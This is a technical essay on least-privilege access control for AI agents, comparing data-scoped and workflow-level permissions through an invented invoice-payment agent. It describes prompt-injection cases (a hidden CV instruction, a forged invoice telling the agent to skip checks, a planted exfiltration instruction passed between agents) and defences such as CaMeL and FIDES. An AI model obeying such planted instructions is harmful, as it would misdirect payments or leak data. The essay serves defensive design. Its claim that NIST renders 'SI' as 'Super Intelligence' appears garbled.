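# Least privilege for AI agent identities: permissions by workflow and permissions by data

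## How AI agents get their identities and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps toward a goal. The tools are ordinary software functions that search a mailbox, query a database, run a command or send a message. Companies use agents to handle calendars, security alerts, software releases and accounts, which requires access to systems built for employees and conventional programs. An agent signs in to these systems as they do, with an account and some form of key, and can then do anything that account is permitted to do.

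Least privilege is an old principle in computer security that a program or user should hold only the permissions its task needs. A permission here is a rule that allows one kind of operation under stated conditions. Companies often use data-scoped controls, which specify the data an identity may read or write. But agents also take actions, such as making payments, sending emails or deploying software, that these controls may not restrict. Workflow-level permissions specify which actions an identity may start, with what arguments, in what order, how often and with whose approval.

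Consider an invented company that receives its suppliers' invoices by email. Its invoice agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and prepares the payment. The agent's tools expose 40 operations, and the task needs seven of them:

- read mail
- read attachments
- read supplier records
- read purchase orders
- read past payments
- create a payment draft
- message the accounts team

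The other 33, such as sending mail outside the company or editing a supplier's bank details, were included because whoever connected the mail and payment systems connected all of them. The company's payment system also has a nightly run, a scheduled program that pays drafts of up to €5,000 without anyone's sign-off.

### One tool call from start to finish

A clerk in the accounts team asks an AI agent to deal with the morning's invoices. The software that runs the agent, called the host, sends the model her request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model answers with structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, in this case to read the newest message in the invoice mailbox. This text is a tool call, an agent's request that makes another system read, write, send or run something. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using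 AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to include both harmless lookups and money transfers.

So far the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened outside it. The host now attaches a credential (a key, token or certificate that proves an identity or carries permissions) and sends the request to the mail service. The service checks who is making the request (authentication) and whether that party may do what it asks (authorization). An agent with a valid token can pass the first check and still fail the second. If both checks succeed, the service returns the message, and the host adds it to the text the model uses to work out its next step. Some rounds later the model requests a payment draft of €3,200, and the same sequence runs with the payment service.

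So the clerk wanted something, the model chose an action, the host held the credential and the payment service acted. Surapani and colleagues argue that older access-control designs handle this separation poorly because they tie a decision to one known user making one known request. The payment service receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but no information about whether the clerk asked for this payment or a sentence in an attachment prompted it, unless someone has built the system to pass that along.

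Many hosts now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing tools to models and calling them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories, with a growing share of the tools taking actions.

### Whose identity, and which permissions

An agent identity is the account or verifiable name by which other systems recognise the agent. The quickest way to supply one is to give the agent a person's login. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern that destroys accountability, because the logs no longer separate what the person did from what the agent did. An agent that runs on someone's laptop under that person's account has the same effect, even if nobody shares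 a password. Another option is a service account, which only software uses. NIST recommends giving each agent a unique identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the user or system that operates it.

Agents also differ in whom they act for. When the clerk makes her request, the invoice agent acts for her, and she passes it part of her authority, which is called delegation. A March 2026 draft at the IETF (2026), the body that writes internet standards, would have systems use the user's identity in each authorization decision and record it in the audit trail. The payment service could then refuse anything the clerk could not do herself. When an incoming email starts the agent instead, there is no clerk, so the agent acts on its own behalf and only its own permissions limit it. If a company uses one service account for both situations, a clerk who isn't allowed to look at past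 payments can ask the agent, which has access, to look at them for her.

Systems express permissions in several ways. Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role and assigns that role to people or programs. Attribute-based access control evaluates facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. For example, a rule might allow the invoice agent to draft a payment only for an active supplier with an open purchase order. OAuth, a widely used authorization standard, lets a program use a limited token issued by a service instead of the user's password. The token's scopes are labels for classes of operation, such as "read mail" or "write payments". OAuth matters for agents because MCP uses it as the primary method of authorization (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Traditional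 OAuth scopes are static and coarse, though. A scope for writing payments could cover drafting, changing and approving them, when the invoice agent needs only to draft them.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the standard statement of least privilege, one of its eight design principles for shared systems. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. The invoice agent violates the principle because it is allowed to perform 33 operations it doesn't need, even if it never performs them.

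A companion principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses an earlier approval. A token that a host obtains in the morning and presents until evening is close to such a shortcut. For agents, complete mediation requires an enforcement point, a component that allows or blocks each tool call before it takes effect.

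Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access decisions to start from no access and add permissions for stated reasons. If someone forgets to add a permission, a refusal soon reveals the mistake, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed for years. They thought the principles worked best as warnings, and that a design that breaks one deserves careful review, though the breach may well turn out not to matter.

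The paper mostly uses the vocabulary of data. Its glossary defines "authorize" as granting access to certain information, and it deals throughout with stored information and the programs that use it. Yet its opening example is about actions. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline might not let reservation agents print the list, so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. That rule concerns a business process, and the reason for it would be hard to work out from a list of who can read which file.

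### The confused deputy

A program can use even a carefully assigned permission on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory called SYSX, and Tymshare had given it a licence to write files there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing information was lost.

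Every component had worked as designed. Hardy found a problem with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse all output to SYSX, but some users might have the right to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, and could not mark which it was using for a given file. A program is a confused deputy when someone leads it to use its own authority for a party that lacks that authority. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. A capability is a reference that both names a file and grants the right to use it, so a customer without one for the billing file cannot name that file as a destination.

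*Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone judged worthy. Unix file permissions work this way, since a program asks to open a file and the request succeeds or fails without the program presenting any particular right. An agent host also creates ambient authority when it attaches the same credential to every tool call. If a stranger's attachment prompts the agent to send a draft, that draft goes out under the same authority as one the clerk asked for.

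Attacks usually arrive through content like that stranger's attachment. In prompt injection, an agent reads text in such content and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, an attacker types a command into a form field. Web developers can reliably prevent this by passing the input to the database in a way that never lets it run as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it, with no inherent division between instructions and data.

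David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could rewrite its compiler, but training a model to favour its user's instructions, or marking outside content as data, only lowers the odds of a successful attack. A company also cannot have the model ignore every instruction it comes across. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents need to follow some of the instructions they read, such as those in their tools' documentation.

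David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can reach the tools directly, and to limit what the tools will do. He also repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The invoice agent cannot follow this rule strictly, because its whole job is to create payment drafts from suppliers' documents, and suppliers have no right to create drafts in the company's system. An attack using a forged invoice for €4,900 with a hidden instruction to skip the purchase-order check would need only the seven operations the agent is permitted to perform.

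### Permission and authority

The forged invoice causes harm during the nightly run, which the agent has no permission to start or change. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can reach directly. Authority is everything a party can cause to happen, including through other services that act for it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro give the example of Alice, who may read a file, and Bob, who may not. If Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file even though he has no permission to. In a mailing list post, Karp (2026) gave an example closer to AI agents, in which someone with permission to call a service that then updates a database has the authority to make that update.

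The invoice agent has permission to create draft payments but not to pay them. However, the nightly run pays drafts of up to €5,000 without a signature, so the agent can in effect pay up to €5,000 at a time. If nothing counts the drafts, ten of them can move €50,000 overnight. An administrator who reviewed the agent's permissions one by one would find no permission to pay.

Miller and Shapiro thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means least permission or least authority, and considered the difference enormous. They illustrated it with two Unix commands that can each copy a file. The command *cp* receives two file names as text, so it needs permission to open every file its user might name. The command *cat*, used with redirection, receives two files that are already open and needs access only to those, although in practice Unix gives it the user's full authority anyway.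 Most tool calls resemble *cp*. When the model passes a supplier number, for example, the credential behind the call must work for every supplier the agent might name.

### Why an agent differs from a fixed program

Least privilege is easier to apply to software whose behaviour someone can inspect beforehand. A phone app is written for a purpose, and its developer declares which permissions it needs. The user sees the list at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app really needs the camera. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that there is no such app to examine with an agent, because the agent works out the program as it carries out a request made in ordinary language.

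One example is a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The narrowest sensible policy lets the agent open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy has to change, but by then the agent's working text contains whatever strangers have posted on the page. Wiping that text and predicting a new policy is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned so far.

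Broad access does more harm in these conditions than it would with a fixed program, which leaves most of its spare permissions unused. NIST warns that an agent may try several routes to its goal, use tools or data that nobody expected it to need, and pick up forgotten credentials. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public, among other questions, how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of the replies, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the centre now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence"), still lists the status as soliciting comments.

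Some agents are less open-ended than one that browses the web on request. The invoice agent does the same job every day, and a person who knows the accounts department could list its seven operations before it runs. But the agent determines the supplier, the amount and the order of the steps on each run, partly from documents that outsiders wrote.

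## What data-scoped controls check and what they leave open

A data-scoped control checks which identity is making a request, which data the request concerns, and whether the request is to read or write. Databases have the most developed rules of this kind. Suppose the payment system in the invoice example keeps its records in PostgreSQL, a common open-source database, and the agent connects through an account called invoice_agent.

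### Tables, columns, rows and labels

The coarsest rules cover a whole table. An administrator can let invoice_agent read the supplier table and add rows to the payment drafts table, but not change or delete anything in either. The manual page for PostgreSQL's *GRANT* command lists these privileges, most of which can also apply to named columns. HCL Software's *Column-level privileges* gives the usual reason for a column rule, using the example of an employee table in which only certain users should see the salaries.

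Row rules are more flexible because they contain a condition. With PostgreSQL's *CREATE_POLICY* command, the administrator names a table, an operation and a role. The administrator then writes one expression for the rows the role can see and another for the rows it may add or alter. A rule for invoice_agent could require every new row to have the status "draft" and belong to an active supplier. A label rule is a row rule that compares a marking on the data with the reader's clearance. CedarDB's *Policies (Row Level Security)* gives the example of a table of secrets with a security level on each row, where an ordinary role can read only the secret at level 1.

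When the agent creates its €3,200 draft, the database checks that invoice_agent may insert into this table and fill these columns, tests the row condition, and adds the row. PostgreSQL runs the condition as part of the query, so the check doesn't depend on what the model has read or how it interprets the clerk's request. Even an agent controlled by a prompt injection can't read the payroll if its account can't. Companies should want this protection, but it depends on which account the agent uses. Superusers skip row rules and a table's owner normally does too, so an agent that uses the owner's login normally skips them as well.

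### Why a data rule may not limit what an agent starts

Data-scoped controls do not restrict actions that touch no protected data. An agent can restart a server or cut a laptop off from the network without reading or changing a row in any table. The invoice agent can also message the accounts team, "Invoice 2217 is approved, please release it today." This message discloses no protected data and alters no record, but a colleague may well act on it.

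The second premise is that one write can set off another service, which then uses its own authority. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap between the data they read*, counts triggering "downstream automations" among the ordinary abilities of production systems. In the invoice example the automation is the nightly run, and the database handles two requests:

| | Morning | Night |
|---|---|---|
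| Identity | invoice_agent | the nightly run's own account |
| Data | one new row in the drafts table | all drafts up to €5,000 |
| Operation | insert | read, then mark as paid |
| Decision | allow | allow |
| Effect outside the database | none | the bank sends €3,200 |

Both decisions are correct. The database never decides whether the invoice agent may pay a supplier €3,200, because it never receives a request in that form.

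Third, permission to read data does not by itself include permission to send it on. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It needs permission to read the records, to disclose them to an outside service if it uses one to process them, to share the draft with a reviewer, and to deliver the result to a particular recipient. Zhou and Zhang want a separate authorization decision at each of these boundaries, since a valid permission at one doesn't establish permission at the next. They also show how a limit can be lost between two boundaries. A user allows the assistant to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential whose only scope is "send mail". The mail service accepts the credential as genuine and would also deliver the summary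 to Bob.

Permitted steps can add up to a result nobody approved. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes an agent authorized to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, it looks up the customer's purchase history, cross-references billing and searches the complaint logs. Its credentials cover every step, but nobody approved assembling a profile of each customer who writes in. Small payment drafts, each permitted, can likewise add up to a total nobody approved.

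Of the four, the second weakens data rules the most. Someone can spot an unlisted action by reading the list of tools, and most people know that reading differs from sending. But the link between a draft and a payment may exist only in the settings of a scheduled job that another team maintains.

### Lists of actions, and rules that protect the money

An experienced administrator might call this bad configuration. Access systems have covered actions as well as data for decades. 2ndQuadrant's *GRANT* page, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, lists EXECUTE, the right to run a stored function, alongside the rights to read and write. The administrator could replace the agent's right to insert drafts with the right to run a function called create_draft, which can look up the purchase order itself and refuse if the amounts differ.

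This reply is fair and refutes the first premise almost completely, because a company can list "restart the server" as a permission as easily as "read the supplier table". RK also attributes agents' excessive access to configuration. Developers connect tools with broad keys and service accounts because that is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and the same keys then go into production. An earlier ISACA article puts more of the blame on the access systems, describing their scopes and roles as too coarse and static for agents. A company can have both problems. But permission to run create_draft restricts an agent only as much as the function's code does. Such functions can also run with their owner's privileges and reach data that the caller can't, which makes each of them a possible confused deputy.

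Data rules can also limit the harm from a payment, even when they don't mention payments. Suppose a column rule lets invoice_agent fill in only the supplier number, order number and amount of a draft, and the payment system takes the bank account from the supplier's record, which the agent can't change. The forged invoice for €4,900 may still produce a draft, and the nightly run may still pay it, but the money goes to the account the real supplier registered. A stranger impersonating that supplier gets nothing, which removes the most obvious reason to attempt the fraud. The company would still have to recover the money, and a dishonest supplier could still profit.

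The administrator could also add a "hold" column, have the nightly run skip every draft on hold, and write a row rule that lets invoice_agent add only drafts with the hold set. An employee would then release them. This data rule prevents the agent from starting a payment. Data rules can therefore limit what an agent initiates when the person writing them knows which values trigger which process.

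### Information-flow control

Ordinary data rules apply when the agent accesses data and don't restrict what it does with the data afterwards. Information-flow control labels the data and keeps the label attached through every later step. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of label. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from reaching destinations not authorized to receive it. Integrity labels record how far the data can be trusted and prevent untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need more trustworthy inputs.

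The system also has to label whatever the agent produces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses a cautious rule in which a result takes on the restrictions of everything that went into it. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read a supplier's record, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the purchase order, only Ben and Carla may read a message that draws on both. Anything made partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. Tool calls are labeled too, so an enforcement point can block an action because of the data that went into it.

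Two designs from 2025 established the approach for agents. CaMeL came from Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a clear account of how it works. Applied to the invoice agent, it would go as follows:

1. A privileged model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches each invoice, extracts the order number and amount, looks up the purchase order, compares the two, and creates a draft if they match. This model never sees an invoice.
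2. An interpreter runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the text of an invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return values such as an amount.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small Python function examines the arguments and their records, and returns allow or deny.

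The hidden instruction to skip the purchase-order check now reaches only the quarantined model, which can't skip the check because the privileged model wrote it into the program before anyone opened the invoice. CaMeL can therefore stop an attack that uses only the agent's seven legitimate operations, which a shorter list of permissions could not do.

The attacker can still influence the values. If the invoice tricks the quarantined model into reporting the number of some other open order, the comparison may succeed and the program will take the branch that creates a draft. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and an agent whose plan included dismissing cookie notices clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. A policy on values helps when it is clear what a tool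 call does. For example, the company could require that the amount in a draft come from its own purchase order, not the invoice. It is hard to write such a policy for Foerster and colleagues' agents, which click at positions on a screen, because the same click might log in or delete a file.

In FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, the planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing a program first. When a tool returns text that is less trustworthy than what the model has seen so far, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then its whole working context becomes untrusted and it loses access to tools that require trust. A policy may make an exception for very short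 answers, such as a yes or no drawn from an untrusted email, because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. An agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, and it may send data through a channel only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. They point out that the second policy limits what a successful prompt injection can leak but doesn't prevent injection by itself.

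### What the tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. With the GPT-4o model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. The security cost a good deal of useful work, as the share of tasks completed without any attack shows:

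| Percentage of tasks completed | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The benchmark had no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of its attacks targets. The zero therefore shows only that the enforcement works when the labels are right. A company would have to label its own data without knowing the attacks in advance.

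Banking is the closest of the four to the invoice agent, and FIDES completed only about half of those tasks. Many of these tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, and the policy then blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. That is reasonable, but accounts work also consists largely of paying what documents ask for.

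CaMeL similarly trades task completion for security. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running CaMeL's released code through an adapter. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but with no attack present the agent completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw's own system completed 59. The adapter may account for some of that shortfall. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, on the median task, CaMeL uses 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent.

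Newer models cope better with CaMeL's restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, with and without CaMeL on each agent. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. On a version of AgentDojo for teams, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as immunity, because adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. But the result makes a low attack count on AgentDojo weak evidence for any defence. The better reason to use information-flow control is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

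### The 2026 successors

The main practical problem is that restrictions accumulate. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) study "label creep", in which everything that sensitive data touches becomes sensitive too, until the system blocks ordinary work. They simulated teams of agents passing data to one another, without using a language model. In teams of five, on a 20-call task with four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central agent raised the share of calls under a sensitive label by about five percentage points compared with the ideal arrangement. Better arrangements reduced label creep but couldn't prevent it, so at some point a person or a trusted program has to relax a label.

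*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a planner built on FIDES that asks a person to vouch for data. For example, if an email contains ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email once or approve ten separate actions. Prudentia also gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them.

Kolluri and colleagues think earlier tests made information-flow control look too restrictive by comparing it with agents that act without approval. Many real agents need approval for each consequential action, and agents with information-flow control can complete more tasks on their own than those agents can. With the o3-mini model and no human help, an agent that needed approval completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. This is a good argument for information-flow control at companies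 where employees now approve agent actions all day, but it doesn't apply to companies that have already stopped requiring approval.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) relaxes a different restriction, CaMeL's ban on tool use by the quarantined model. It lets an agent that reads untrusted data keep its tools, and the agent's labels determine which calls it may still make.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) addresses a hazard much like the nightly run. In its example, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. Checking the agent's labels just before the call finds nothing wrong, because the agent hasn't read the ledger yet. APPA instead checks the label the call would produce, then checks the result when it returns. It also logs completed actions, so a policy can require that an approval came first. When it blocks a call, it looks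 for a permitted way to continue, such as a missing prerequisite or a ruling that covers this one call. No attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded test runs, and the agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their work.

Handoffs between agents remain a weak point. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents treated this instruction as data. The coordinating agent then placed the summary inside its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instruction and sent the email. Across the team version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with it on each agent. No attacks succeeded once the agents passed instructions and data through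 separate channels. As with Zhou and Zhang's mail credential, a restriction was correct on one side of a boundary and missing on the other.

CaMeL's policies also examine one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent, including one that cuts a computer off from the network without approval, and a simplified CaMeL caught only the plan that used an untrusted value. They deliberately chose plans outside what CaMeL can express, so the count illustrates a gap but doesn't measure how often it matters. Costa and colleagues had already noted that a system like theirs could keep a history and check rules against it, as APPA now does. Such rules are effectively workflow-level permissions.

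### How much of the argument survives

Controls on data can govern actions. A "hold" column can stop a payment from starting, and CaMeL and FIDES block tool calls based on where the data behind them came from. But a rule based only on identity, object and operation can't distinguish a harmless draft from one that becomes a payment overnight.

These systems still need someone to decide which actions are consequential. Kolluri and colleagues' version always allows a tool that is classified as inconsequential. The invoice agent has a tool called "create payment draft", described as adding a record for later review, and someone could reasonably classify it as inconsequential. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an effect contract that lists the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make in other systems. This tool's contract would have to state that the company pays drafts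 of up to €5,000 the same night, and someone would have to revise it whenever the finance department changed the limit. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that checks based on an incomplete contract may miss unauthorized behaviour.

Labels also don't prevent an agent from making mistakes with trustworthy data. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attackers, but not as a guard against a model that misreads its task. For example, the invoice agent might overlook last week's payment and draft a second one for the same order. The second payment would pass the label checks because the request came from the clerk and the amount from the company's own purchase order, so the nightly run would pay the supplier twice.

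## Permissions defined by workflow

A workflow-level permission can take into account what has already happened to an order. For example, a bookkeeper would refuse a second payment draft for an order the company had already paid, however trustworthy the paperwork looked. Businesses had such rules on paper long before researchers began to write them for computers in the 1980s.

### Approved transactions and separate duties

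In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on security in business computing. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that earlier research had served the defence establishment's need for secrecy and neglected integrity, which matters more to companies. Integrity here means that records stay correct and match events outside the computer. Their proposed policy, now known as the Clark–Wilson model, consisted of well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

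A well-formed transaction is a program that changes records only in approved ways and leaves them consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a program that debits one account also credits another. Users in the Clark–Wilson model can't edit important records directly. The system keeps a list of triples, each made up of a user, a program, and the records that the user may change with that program. A create_draft function for the invoice agent would be a well-formed transaction, provided the agent had no other way to add a draft.

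Separation of duty divides a process among several people so that no one can complete it alone. In Clark and Wilson's example of buying goods, different people authorize the purchase order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived, while four separate employees would have to conspire to commit the same fraud.

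The invented company's invoice agent creates the drafts and another account pays them, but only the agent makes a decision about drafts up to €5,000, because the nightly run pays them without review. Having a second AI agent approve the drafts would help less than having a person do it if both agents used the same model and read the same invoices, since a hidden instruction that fooled one could easily fool the other.

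### Permissions that switch on and off

A Clark–Wilson triple stays in force until an administrator removes it, even when there is no work to do. Thomas and Sandhu proposed organizing access around long-lived tasks instead in *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* (1993), and developed the idea in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)* (1997). They argued that conventional systems turn permissions on too early and leave them on long after the task has ended, and that no administrator could follow every task closely enough to correct this by hand.

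The basic unit of task-based authorization controls (TBAC), the authorization-step, is modelled on signing a paper form. For example, all sales clerks may be allowed to sign sales orders, but one clerk, Tom, signs order 1208. His signature switches on certain permissions for a limited time. Each permission also has a usage count that falls with every use, and the system switches the permission off when the count reaches zero.

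For the invoice agent, a step could proceed like this:

1. Before an invoice arrives, the step is dormant and the agent can't create any drafts.
2. A clerk asks the agent to handle invoice 2217, which invokes the step. The system looks for a matching purchase order.
3. The amounts match, so the step becomes valid. The agent may now create one draft for €3,200.
4. If the supplier calls about a mistake, the clerk can put the step on hold. The permission stops working but the clerk can reinstate it.
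5. The agent creates the draft. The count falls from one to zero, and the step becomes invalid.

A permission is usually written as an element of S × O × A, the set of possible combinations of subject, object and action. Thomas and Sandhu add a usage count, U, and an authorization step, AS, giving S × O × A × U × AS. For example, permission to insert a row into a drafts table becomes permission to insert one row, for invoice 2217. This prevents a duplicate payment as long as the company allows only one authorization step per purchase order. If every new request created a new step, the usage count would restart and the agent could insert another row.

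A rule can also require one step to come before another, or prevent two steps from being valid at the same time. The system can also record who signed each step, which makes dynamic separation of duty possible. A clerk may then start the work on one invoice and approve another, but can't do both for the same invoice.

Thomas and Sandhu were still building a prototype, so their paper describes a design but reports no tests of it. The design also depends on someone having written down the steps of the task, which an accounts department can usually do but a person asking a browser agent to sort out a problem usually can't.

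### The parts of a workflow-level permission

A full permission for an agent's workflow specifies:

- who or what may start it
- which tools the agent may use
- what limits apply to the arguments
- who may receive messages, data or money
- which steps must come first, and which must not occur together
- how many actions the agent may take over a period, or what they may total
- which actions need approval, and from whom
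- when the permission expires

Argument limits matter because the same tool can take small or large actions. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) describes a support agent that is meant to give small goodwill refunds. The billing system offers only one scope for changes, "billing:write", so the agent can also refund a $10,000 order in full when a customer asks. Auth0, which sells access-control software, proposes a permission to refund orders up to a stored limit, such as $50. The agent's software sends the amount with each request, and a request for $75 fails. If the request also includes a limit, the stored limit overrides it.

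A value within its limit can still come from the wrong source. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, while a malicious message elsewhere supplies a different account. The attack uses the expected payment tool and amount, so checking those would not stop it. ToolFence allows the payment only if the account came from the bill the user chose. In tests on AgentDojo with the Qwen3-max model, it reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and lowered the task completion rate without attacks by 2.0 percentage points.

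An approved list of recipients is easy to write but may stop few payments. *APort Vault* (2026) reports attacks replayed against payment agents under several policies. Under the three policies with such a list, agents requested a payment in 28,543 of 76,842 evaluations, and 99.4% of the requests named an approved recipient, so the list alone would have let them through. However, 97.2% of the requests came from a single setup whose instructions authorized transfers to that recipient, so the result doesn't show how often attackers would choose an approved recipient in other setups.

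To enforce the order of steps, the system needs a record of what the agent has done. In an example from *MENTOR* (2026), an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance. The enforcement software blocks the booking and reports the missing check, so the agent can perform it and try again. The record must come from sources the agent can't fabricate. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that updates its facts only from actual tool results and the user's own messages. An invoice agent therefore couldn't satisfy a rule requiring a purchase order check by writing that it had done one. MENTOR uses a language model to convert task descriptions and tool outputs into structured events, and an error in that conversion could cause an otherwise exact check to give the wrong result.

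Surapani and colleagues recommend new approval from the owner for high-risk actions. They count external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments as high-risk. That would mean asking someone to approve every invoice payment, so a company that wants the agent to save time needs to set an amount below which it can pay without asking. Auth0 would let its support agent issue a $5 refund on its own but have it ask a person to approve a $2,000 refund, showing that person the amount, the customer and the order.

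A permission should expire when its task ends or its time limit passes, whichever comes first. Surapani and colleagues point out that a token can remain valid after the task it was issued for has ended, and that a call valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth. If the clerk cancels the request after ten minutes, a two-hour permission should end then too.

### Five levels of least privilege

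Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels, which cover some of the same ground:

| Level | What it restricts | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | the tools the agent can see | seven operations instead of 40 |
| Invocation | whether this step needs this tool | no draft before the purchase-order check |
| Argument | the object, recipient or amount | this supplier, €3,200 |
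| Data | how much of a tool's output reaches the model | the order's balance, without the supplier's bank details |
| Delegation | what a helper agent receives | a helper that reads attachments can't create drafts |

The data and delegation levels are useful because a workflow policy could specify every action and still leave open how much the agent learns or passes on. But each level applies to a single call or handoff, so forty calls could satisfy all five levels and still have a combined effect that nobody wanted. Surapani and colleagues treat time limits and combined effects as separate requirements, and a workflow policy needs both.

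### A policy for the invoice agent

The company could write its policy as follows:

```
Workflow:    pay a supplier's invoice
Start:       a clerk's request, or new mail in the invoice mailbox
Tools:       the seven operations the task needs
Arguments:   the draft matches the purchase order's supplier and amount
             the draft is for €5,000 or less
Recipients:  money goes to the bank account in the supplier's record
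             messages go to the accounts team
Order:       read the purchase order and past payments, then create the draft
Limits:      one draft per purchase order
             €20,000 in drafts per day, for all agents together
Approval:    a manager who did not start the run may allow a draft
             that exceeds the €5,000 or €20,000 limit
Expiry:      when the run ends, or after two hours
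```

The agent reads invoice 2217, finds an order for €3,200, checks past payments and proposes a draft for €3,200. Every condition holds, so the enforcement point allows the draft.

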